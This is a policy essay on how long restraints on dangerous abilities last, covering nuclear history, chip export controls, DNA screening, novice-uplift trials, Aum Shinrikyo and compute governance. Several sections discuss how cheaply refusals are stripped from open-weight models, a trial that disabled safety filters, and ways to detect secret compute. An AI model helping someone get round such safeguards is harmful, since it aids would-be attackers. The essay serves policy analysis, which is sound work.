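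Judging by the record, most states that try to build their own chip supply will probably take much longer than outsiders expect, and many will fail. But China finished one huge technical project after losing its foreign help, so its rivals would be unwise to count on bad management to stop it from doing the same with chips.

### What other countries did with the time

A project that lasts many years gives other countries time to discover it and respond with sanctions, negotiation, sabotage or an attack. All of these have happened to nuclear programmes.

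Libya is the best case for sanctions and bargaining. By October 2003 it had spent 33 years trying to build a nuclear weapon without getting one. That month, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya, and in December it gave up the programme in return for better relations. The delay mattered because it gave Libya time to decide that it had more to gain from trade.

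Warning came before all three of the later successes and did not prevent them:

- The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear work in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's cooperation and restored the aid. It cut the aid again in 1990, when Pakistan probably already had a usable weapon.
- In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. The government called off its test under foreign pressure, then went on to build six weapons. It dismantled them around 1990 for its own reasons and told the world in 1993.
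- North Korea was already in open conflict with inspectors in 1993. An agreement the next year froze its known reactor and associated plants for about eight years but then broke down, and North Korea had a successful test in 2009, about 16 years after the first crisis.

In each case other governments knew enough to act, but they put another goal first, feared a war, or made an agreement that did not last. The time between detection and completion is useful only to a government that is willing to accept the risks and sacrifices of responding.

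Physical programmes can also stay hidden. The IAEA and Western intelligence services came across Iraq's large secret nuclear project only after the 1991 Gulf War, nine years after the project began. Iraq had invaded Kuwait for unrelated reasons, and its defeat ended the project. Inspections are now stricter and satellite images much better, but Iraq shows that size alone does not guarantee detection.

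### Sabotage and attack

Other states have tried many ways to stop Iran's nuclear programme, including a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged about a thousand machines at one of its nuclear plants. RAND mentions the programme as one of several heavily protected targets that attackers have breached. State hackers who could get into a guarded plant cut off from the internet would probably find an AI company easier to breach, because its product has to be online for customers to use.

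A 2015 agreement limited how far Iran could enrich uranium, but it later collapsed. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In September the UN restored sanctions after European governments triggered the "snapback" procedure (Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*). Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026.

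The fighting died down in April 2026, but there was still no agreement in November. Inspectors visited Iran almost daily before June 2025. Iran has shut them out of the bombed sites since the first attacks, and they cannot say where the 440 kilograms are, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States now offers a $20 million reward for the kind of information inspectors used to collect. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

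Besides the harm of the war itself, attacking a project can therefore end the monitoring that made an early response possible. The attacks may still have delayed Iran. Grossi said in autumn 2026 that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But inspectors can see these sites only by satellite and might not know about a new one.

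An attack can also make a state try harder. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that Hymans does not consider a real threat. Iraq's scientists were outraged, and its secret weapons project began the next year. Ploughshares' *When Nuclear Proliferators Fail* summarises a warning about Iran that Hymans gave well before the recent strikes. He said bombing could persuade a government to commit fully to a weapon and push its scientists to overcome poor management. Iraq's secret project still failed, so stronger motivation is not always enough.

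### Does denial push a state to build?

Denial may have the same effect as an attack, because a state whose suppliers refuse to sell has a very good reason to spend decades learning to make what it needs. It has little reason to do that while it can still buy.

Britain is an early example. In 1946 the US Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Britain started its own project and tested a weapon in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958. British leaders probably wanted their own bomb in any case, so it is hard to say how much the ban influenced them. But the ban did not stop Britain from getting a bomb, and it made Britain learn to do the work alone.

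Applied to chips, the same argument is that American controls have sped up China's effort to replace ASML and Nvidia. Some evidence supports this. Chinese chipmakers avoided domestic lithography machines while they could buy better ones, but since the controls began they have accepted heavy losses of chips in order to use domestic equipment. The revenue of the largest Chinese toolmakers has also multiplied.

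The reply is that China had decided to become independent long before the controls tightened. The Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, and the main state chip fund from 2014. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47 per cent more than in 2014) and 344 billion in 2024 (69 per cent more than in 2019). So the spending was already growing quickly, and it grew somewhat faster after the controls tightened. Some of the acceleration may have had other causes, such as the worldwide boom in AI.

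Both sides are probably right about different things. China already had the goal before the controls, which gave its toolmakers customers. Those customers may matter more, since a government can finance a machine but can't easily make a profitable factory rely on it. Huawei and its partners became serious about lithography only around 2021, after the United States had cut Huawei off from its chip suppliers. Nobody can measure how much later this would have happened without the controls.

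Lifting the controls now would probably also fail to persuade China to stop replacing foreign suppliers. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing blocked bulk imports to protect demand for domestic chips. China may always have intended to replace foreign suppliers, or it may have learned from the controls not to rely on those suppliers again. In either case, selling to China would not restore the old dependence.

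Even if controls greatly sped up China's development of its own EUV machines, denial would not necessarily be a mistake. Suppose, with invented dates, that China would have had its own machines in 2050 without controls, but gets them in 2040 because of controls that began in 2020. The suppliers withhold the machines for 20 years, but lose the power to refuse them from 2040 to 2050. That is a good exchange if the 2020s and 2030s are the dangerous decades, but a bad one if the need to refuse is greatest in the 2040s. Using the power to refuse can make it disappear sooner, so a government that expects to need it most in the distant future has a reason to use it sparingly now.

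## How does the gap look to a small group?

A small group can get a free AI model without refusals, but it can't afford to make its own advanced chips, rockets or gene-length DNA. It has to buy them, so a chokepoint stops the group only if every seller turns it down. It is less clear how much the free model would help. In the largest public trial so far, novices with AI models completed a difficult series of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

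### What five people can afford

A group of five people with $100,000 and no government support could download an altered model for free and run it on their own computers. To run Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, they could rent enough chips for about $54 an hour. At that rate, their money would last 77 days of continuous use.

A small group would need three times its budget to buy a benchtop DNA machine, about 900 times to copy the cheapest private rocket programme, and 200,000 times to build a leading chip factory. With $1 million, the group could afford the DNA machine but not the other two, and the machine makes only short pieces of DNA.

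Recruiting is as big a problem as money. A government can assign specialists to a secret project, but a small group has to persuade them, and anyone it approaches may go to the police. If each specialist independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the group (an invented figure), a group that approaches 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of being reported. Building a rocket takes hundreds of engineers, whereas a group can get an altered model without recruiting anyone.

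A small group also has no territory of its own, so police who discover its project can search the building and arrest everyone that day. A state's rivals can respond to a discovery by bargaining, imposing sanctions or attacking, but all of these take time and may fail. Being seen is therefore far more damaging for a group than for a state, provided that the police are looking.

### One sale is enough

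A state that wants its own chip industry needs hundreds of machines, plus years of spare parts and maintenance. If one seller in ten lets an order through by mistake, the state is still far from its goal, but a small group may need only one order.

Suppose that DNA providers refuse nine out of ten dangerous orders but tell nobody. A group that keeps trying will eventually succeed, after ten orders on average. Now suppose that each refusal also has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an arrest. The group's chance of getting its order before the police arrive is then

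0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)

or about 36 per cent. If half of all refusals led to an arrest, it would fall to 18 per cent. These figures are invented and treat the orders as independent, but they show why it matters so much that certified American suppliers will have to report flagged orders. Without reports, better screening only makes a patient group place more orders.

### Who gives up after a refusal?

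A refusal can stop someone who asks a chatbot on impulse for help with a crime. People who have already decided to commit the crime are willing to spend several evenings looking for another source of help, but they need only a few minutes to find an altered model.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards barely slow down people with a reason to continue. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices sensitive biology problems and access to several leading models of 2025. Of the participants with models, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers inferred this mostly from participants' written comments, and someone who met a refusal might not have mentioned it. The problems were also test questions, which may be less likely to trigger a refusal than an open request for a weapon. The result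 is therefore weak evidence about the best-defended models of late 2026.

Criminologists have long studied whether people give up when a crime becomes slightly harder or commit it elsewhere, which they call displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. It found displacement in 26 per cent of the cases where researchers had looked for it. In another 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measures did not cover. Where crime moved, usually only part of it moved, so the measures still reduced the total.

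A likely reason is that many offenders take opportunities as they come and don't think it worth the effort to find new ones. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in 1984, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day.

If users of AI models behave similarly, refusals stop more people than the low price of an altered model would suggest. But there are three reasons to think that the comparison holds only in part:

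- Most of these studies asked whether crime moved to nearby streets. Someone who changes AI models is changing tools. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* warns that researchers know far less about changes of target and tactics, and that this is an important gap for crimes like terrorism.
- A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn which houses are empty and who might be watching. Someone who switches to an altered model can keep asking the same questions from the same chair.
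- A city that prevents half its burglaries has done very well. For an attack that could kill thousands, the outcome depends on the few most committed people, who are the least likely to give up.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a crime, and 900 give up when it refuses. If the crime is petty fraud and all 1,000 would have stolen similar amounts, the refusals prevent 90% of the losses. If it is a biological attack that only the ten most determined people could complete, the refusals may prevent nothing, because those ten are probably among the 100 who carry on.

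Difficult projects also put off casual users, even when no AI refuses to help them. Someone who gives up after one refused request would probably have given up after the first failed experiment. Refusals therefore add the most protection against crimes that someone could complete in an afternoon.

### What an unrestricted model adds

People without scientific training can write much better laboratory instructions with an AI model. AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step instructions for recovering a virus. Those with leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

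Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented rate), its odds would be 0.25. Odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit on biology problems solvable at a computer. Their 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models outscored experts without them, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

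The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which means many participants were using them poorly. On one virology task, where both groups had received the key scientific paper, the models gave no measurable benefit. The researchers suspect that much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source.

None of these participants had to make anything work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The researchers turned off the models'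 safety filters, so the trial comes fairly close to testing an unrestricted model.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a long list that included useless ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories commonly use. Together these resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

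| Result | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance, but other measures showed signs of a modest benefit. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

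So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, both far too high.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which gives a range of plausible effects instead of a yes or no. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is somewhat less trustworthy than one planned in advance.

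### Why the results differ

The trial and the protocol study measured different things, so both results can be right. A laboratory project requires more than good instructions. Participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what careful work looks like. Eight weeks was also long enough for the internet group to find good instructions without a model. People with models made their first request for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

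Bad advice from the models was another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) analysed the messages between participants and models during the trial. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

If novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, better models will help them only slowly, but if the models misled them, the trial's result may already be out of date. The evidence suggests that both contributed. The models misled people most in assembling DNA, which required choosing the right pieces, and 2026 models should do better there. Keeping cells free of contamination also takes steady hands and practice.

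On general tests, the best open-weight models now match or exceed the closed models in the trial. A group with enough hardware could therefore use a free model that is better than the ones the participants had.

AISI has a higher estimate of how much models can help novices in a laboratory. In its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. AISI gives no figures for its studies, and the novices who used the model more may also have been more diligent, which could explain the link.

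The trial also supplied the laboratory, materials and safety training, which a small group would have to arrange itself. Participants could request the DNA and other supplies that screening is meant to withhold, and they carried out separate tasks instead of one continuous project.

If wrong answers hold novices back, a developer could in principle use them as a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may work better than refusals, because a refusal prompts determined users to look elsewhere while a false answer wastes their time. But 83 per cent of their participants with models tried to check the answers, and someone with several models can compare them. A model that gives false answers to suspected terrorists would also sometimes give them to students and doctors. And a developer can't enforce either safeguard on an altered open-weight model.

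### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and people than any small group is likely to have, and it still failed to make a biological weapon. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its assets were reportedly more than $1 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2001). According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and about a dozen members of its inner circle carried out its attacks.

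The cult turned to mass killing after it did badly in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. Over the next five years it released what it thought were biological weapons several times, apparently without harming anyone. But it killed 22 people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That count includes two people who died of their injuries many years later. Thousands more fell ill.

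| Obstacle | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | fear that police could trace purchases; arrests that led the cult to dismantle its facilities | the same arrests; Japan passed a law against making sarin only after the attacks |
| Material | the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain | equipment and materials were on the open market |
| Skill | the lead scientist had no practical experience with bacteria | trained staff could follow known methods |

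The legal obstacle affected the cult even though nobody refused it anything. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, apparently because it feared that investigators would trace an order back to it after an attack. Sales records can therefore deter a group from trying to buy, at least if the group hopes to get away with its crime.

Still, better materials would probably not have been enough. Bleek thinks that the cult would have struggled at every later step too. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed cult members. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. (Bleek's account draws on the same interviews, so the two are not independent.)

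An AI model might have made up for some of the missing expertise, but it couldn't have corrected mistakes that nobody in the cult wanted to hear about. When a member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin and showed no sign of illness, the cult ignored the evidence and went on to spray the liquid around Tokyo. Its senior members exaggerated their progress to please their leader, much as scientists have done in badly run nuclear programmes.

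The chemical programme is the more worrying precedent because it depended more on written knowledge, which models are good at supplying. Prevention in such cases has to rely more on controlling materials. Those controls are stronger now than they were then, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade in many of the ingredients.

Police could have stopped the cult much earlier. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, though the police knew nothing about them. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the Tokyo attack. A Japanese defence academic told the Los Angeles Times that the government had overlooked the cult's weapons work for more than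 five years. Small groups are much easier to stop than states once somebody investigates them, but almost nobody investigated this one despite the visible signs.

It is hard to know how much to generalise from one very strange cult. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the cult's failure as a sign that large-scale biological attacks may be much harder than many people claim. Bleek agrees that they are harder than people often suggest, but he blames much of the failure on bungling and warns that a later group may be more competent. Both could be right, because failure by a rich and persistent group is good evidence that the task was hard in the early 1990s, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be for a careful group with today's models and cheaper DNA.

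### Attacks that need no materials

Hacking requires a computer and an internet connection, and nobody can screen purchases of those for signs of bad intent. Unlike someone making a biological weapon, a hacker doesn't need to order a dangerous strain or keep cells alive. The remaining protections are the victim's own defences, the police, and whatever the model's developer does to prevent misuse. Prevention therefore depends much more on refusals and account checks in hacking than in biology.

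The novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out the model's advice by hand, but a hacker can let the model do the work. AISI reports that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, those suited to someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best models completed half of these tasks, and one model had solved tasks that usually require a human with more than ten years of experience. By the summer of 2026, a free model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a whole company network.

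Criminology is a better guide to computer crime than to biological weapons. Many people commit computer crimes and most of them do limited damage, so a measure that deters half of them is well worth having. A teenager who wants to break into his school's computers may well give up if an AI model refuses to help. An identity check would also discourage him, because the developer would have his name.

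Someone who finds an altered model leaves no such record if he runs it at home, but his hardware limits which models he can run. A criminal gang can rent enough chips to run the largest open-weight model ten hours a day for about $16,000 a month, if the chips' owner doesn't object. A teenager may have to wait up to a year for a model that fits on his own graphics card. Refusals can therefore delay a poor hacker longer than the four to seven months they delay a state.

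## What does the gap imply for where restraint should be placed?

A restraint delays a project most when it withholds something the project needs and can't get quickly. Biological weapons and leading AI models depend on physical goods of this kind, but hacking doesn't. People disagree about how far to rely on physical controls, refusals or better defences, and much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how long a restraint will last.

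### When a project faces two obstacles

Suppose that altering a model takes one day, that building a chip supply takes ten years, and that a team can work on both at once. A project that needs both takes ten years, since the altered model is no use until the chips arrive, but if either one is enough, the team can finish in a day by altering the model.

| Change to the obstacles | Project needs both | Either is enough |
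|---|---|---|
| none | 10 years | 1 day |
| altering the model takes 100 days | 10 years | 100 days |
| building the chip supply takes 20 years | 20 years | 1 day |

If a project has to both remove an AI model's refusals and make chips, making the refusals a hundred times harder to remove won't delay it, because making the chips still takes longer. Doubling the time it takes to make chips adds no delay when either step is enough, since the project can remove the refusals sooner.

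The obstacles can also affect each other. If an unrestricted model helped the engineers finish the chip supply in eight years, a day spent removing its refusals would save them two years.

Finishing dates matter most when the actor is a state. With small groups, how many get through matters more, and a weak obstacle can still reduce that number. Suppose 1,000 people want to attempt something that needs both an unrestricted model and a controlled good. If sellers turn away nine in ten, 100 get through. If refusals independently put off half of the 1,000, only 50 do. But if the sellers would have turned away everyone who gives up after a refusal, 100 still get through. Since the most determined people are the least likely to give up, the number is probably closer to 100 for the worst crimes.

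### How long is left to respond

The response window is the time that other people have to spare after noticing a project and acting against it:

response window = build time − time to detection − time to respond

If a chip supply takes ten years to build, and rivals notice after two years and need three to respond, they have a five-year window to negotiate, or to try a mild measure before a harsh one. A negative window means the response comes too late. Iraq's nuclear project ran for nine years before inspectors found it. If the project had needed ten years in all and the response had taken three, the window would have been minus two years.

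A country that cheats with chips already in use gives much less warning than one that needs a new chip supply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has paused. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower had been learning from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating two years in has far more computing power and needs only 5.7 months.

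The table uses Gan's build times for the secret projects, which he describes as illustrative. The detection and response times are invented.

| Project | Build time | Detection | Response | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chip supply | 10 years | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Secret catch-up from the start of a pause | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Secret catch-up from two years into the pause | 5.7 months | 6 months | 3 months | −3.3 months |
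| Altering an open-weight model | 10 minutes | 1 day | 1 week | about −8 days |

No realistic speed of detection would make the last row positive. But someone who alters a model may still need months to carry out his plan, and police can use that time if another step attracts their attention.

Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully 3.2, and cheating unsuccessfully 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. But inspectors have to reach that chance of detection while there is still time to respond. If that time halves, they must work twice as fast, which costs more. On Gan's assumptions, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost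 half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, which is still shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed.

The agreement is harder to sustain when the two countries have equal computing power. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's original monitoring cost, the two countries would never have a reason to start the agreement.

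*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) provides some evidence on how quickly inspectors might find a secret project. It reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips ever produced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves around a million chips unaccounted for. Hiding 100,000 of them in one place would be difficult but not impossible.

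A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it possible to power such a site covertly. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, the same computing would need only about 12 megawatts, and about 500 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10.

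### Restraint in hardware

Supporters of restraint in hardware, such as Sastry and colleagues, argue that chips are the one ingredient of advanced AI that governments can reliably count and withhold. Heim adds in an interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that most AI developers use chips in cloud companies' data centres, and that a cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer at any time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "pause button" that would make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible".

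One of the most detailed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI much smarter than people would plausibly cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The weights of the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, fill 18 H100s, so the limit would also affect people who run it privately, unless they accept slower equipment.

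Better algorithms weaken any such limit. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to keep restricting that ability (16 / 3³ ≈ 0.6). Inspectors would then have to look for single machines in offices and homes.

Supporters have three replies to this:

- Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms as well. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind, which may be few enough to watch.
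- Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit regularly. This keeps the limit effective but brings more and more people under it.
- Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep coming from the few developers with the most chips.

The last reply works if the danger comes from whichever models are the most capable at the time, but not if it comes from a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid. That ability keeps getting cheaper even after more capable models appear.

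Hardware limits would also take years to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the chips would reach wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China could be making 7 nm chips in volume on its own machines by 2032. Nobody could force it to put foreign meters in those chips, so meters might become common just as they become harder to require.

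### Delay as time to adapt

Some people accept that dangerous abilities will spread and want to use the delay before they do to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that an ability that at first takes a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium to make. At first, inspectors could guard the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

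Toner would use the adaptation buffer to stockpile protective equipment, screen DNA orders and help power companies improve their security. She supports keeping new models closed for a while because this lengthens the buffer. Testing models early for dangerous abilities lengthens it too, since people can start preparing sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparations by the stage at which they act. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company can make the staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents so that stolen files are worth less. The company can do all of this without knowing which model the criminals used, or whether it was open or closed.

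The problem is that governments adapt slowly. The latest American DNA screening policy takes full effect 26 months after the White House's original deadline, roughly four to six times as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against.

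Toner concedes much of this. She does not rate humanity's chances highly if AI advances very fast, and she does not claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. But she argues that preparing is still a better use of effort than trying to withhold an ability forever. AI may also speed up some of the preparation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions rewriting old, insecure software and developing medical treatments. These uses of AI help most with hacking, where a defender can install a repair in days. A government may need years to build vaccine factories and stockpiles against a biological attack, so it can't wait for each new model before it starts.

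### Resilience instead of denial

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of withholding AI. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a society that had not prepared.

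Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to escalate. A government that wanted to keep an ability from everyone would have to restrict open-weight models, and then perhaps license each new release. The American government once tried to control encryption software in a similar way, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now relies on encryption.

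Their model for a better approach is the automated search for flaws in software. For years, free programs have found flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. Still, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

Derek Thompson, the writer Kapoor and Narayanan are answering, thinks AI is different because even its developers can't predict which dangerous abilities will emerge. That is a reason for caution, but also for defences that don't depend on prediction. DNA screening works the same way whether a dangerous order was based on an AI model's advice or on a textbook.

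Governments' record is a bigger problem. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has done little of this so far. A government that chose resilience over denial and then failed to deliver it would have neither. They reply that denial gains a few months at most, so governments have to get better at ordinary policy anyway.

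Their argument is convincing for hacking but less so for biology, where they themselves propose screening DNA orders. Screening puts restraint at a physical chokepoint, so the argument mainly counts against putting it in the model. They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is nearly true of using a published model, but training a leading one still takes thousands of chips from a very concentrated supply chain.

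### Open weights and concentrated power

Defenders of open weights often worry more about who controls AI than about who misuses it. Bernardi and colleagues list benefits of publishing weights, including spreading decisions among more people, limiting large companies' market power and letting outsiders examine the models. For someone with these concerns, the low price of removing refusals is partly an advantage. If a government pressed a developer to train its model to avoid discussing official corruption, users of an open-weight version could undo that training too.

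But publication is permanent, and it gives the same power to the few people who want to kill others. People have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of others without their consent, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge. A defender of publication can reply that oppressive governments have killed far more people than terrorists, so a measure that strengthens governments to stop terrorists may cause more deaths than it prevents.

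This reply is stronger for some abilities than for others. Hardly anyone needs help with weapons biology to stay free of a company or a government, so open weights still serve nearly all of their purpose if a developer leaves that subject out of the training text. Hacking is a harder case, because the skills that let a criminal attack a hospital also let a journalist find spyware on his phone.

Open weights also spread power less widely than they seem to. A medium-sized company can afford the chips to run Kimi K3, but most people can't. Only a few developers can train such a model, and they can stop releasing the weights at any time. Even so, a model that thousands of organisations can run is much harder for one government to control than one that runs only on its developer's servers.

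### If restraint has to last for decades

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, after making itself reasonably safe, takes its time deciding what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. It might last decades or much longer.

A barrier that takes ten years to get past outlasts most governments. That is a long time for a policy but a short one for a civilisation, because even a small yearly risk of failure becomes serious over a century.

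The barrier is also unlikely to stay at ten years. If better tools halve the time it takes to build a chip supply every 20 years, building one will take only five years after the first 20, and the five-year response window calculated above will disappear (5 − 2 − 3 = 0). Governments could recover 3.5 years of it by cutting detection to six months and their response to one year. So somebody has to keep monitoring and renewing the barrier. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review controls on computing at least once a year, to check whether they have become too lax or needlessly strict.

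Heim has never claimed that chip controls could do this job alone. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, recorded when GPT-4 was new, he said that stopping access forever would be a very high burden and that the controls buy time.

Refusals would be even less effective in a long halt. Closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones only because their developers keep improving them. If the leaders stopped and everyone else could still train and publish models up to the same level, the lead would be gone within months. Everything any model could do would then be available without refusals. To prevent this, governments would have to stop the publication of weights no later than they stopped the leaders.

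A halt would also have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They also consider getting rid of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips under inspection so that people can keep using today's AI. Inspection seems reasonable for a halt of five or ten years, but over a century the inspectors would have to succeed every year against states that already owned the chips and might need only months to use them.

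### Who holds the chokepoint?

A physical supply chokepoint that stops a terrorist would probably also stop a dissident, a competitor or a poor country. AI refusals are easier to get around, so they are a poor restraint and also a poor tool of oppression.

Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to use government control over chips against their rivals, and that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent. Hackers could also target a remote off switch and use it to shut down other people's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that countries that import chips will resist giving this kind of power to the few countries that produce them. The IAEA is only a partial precedent, since it works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors.

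Even a holder that isn't tyrannical can misuse a chokepoint. The US government now earns money when it relaxes a control it introduced for security, because it collects a tariff on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government that profits from such sales may find it harder to refuse one on safety grounds.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates tools that an authoritarian government could use. They argue that without the plan, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade readers who expect such a technology soon, but it gives other readers little reason to accept the monitoring.

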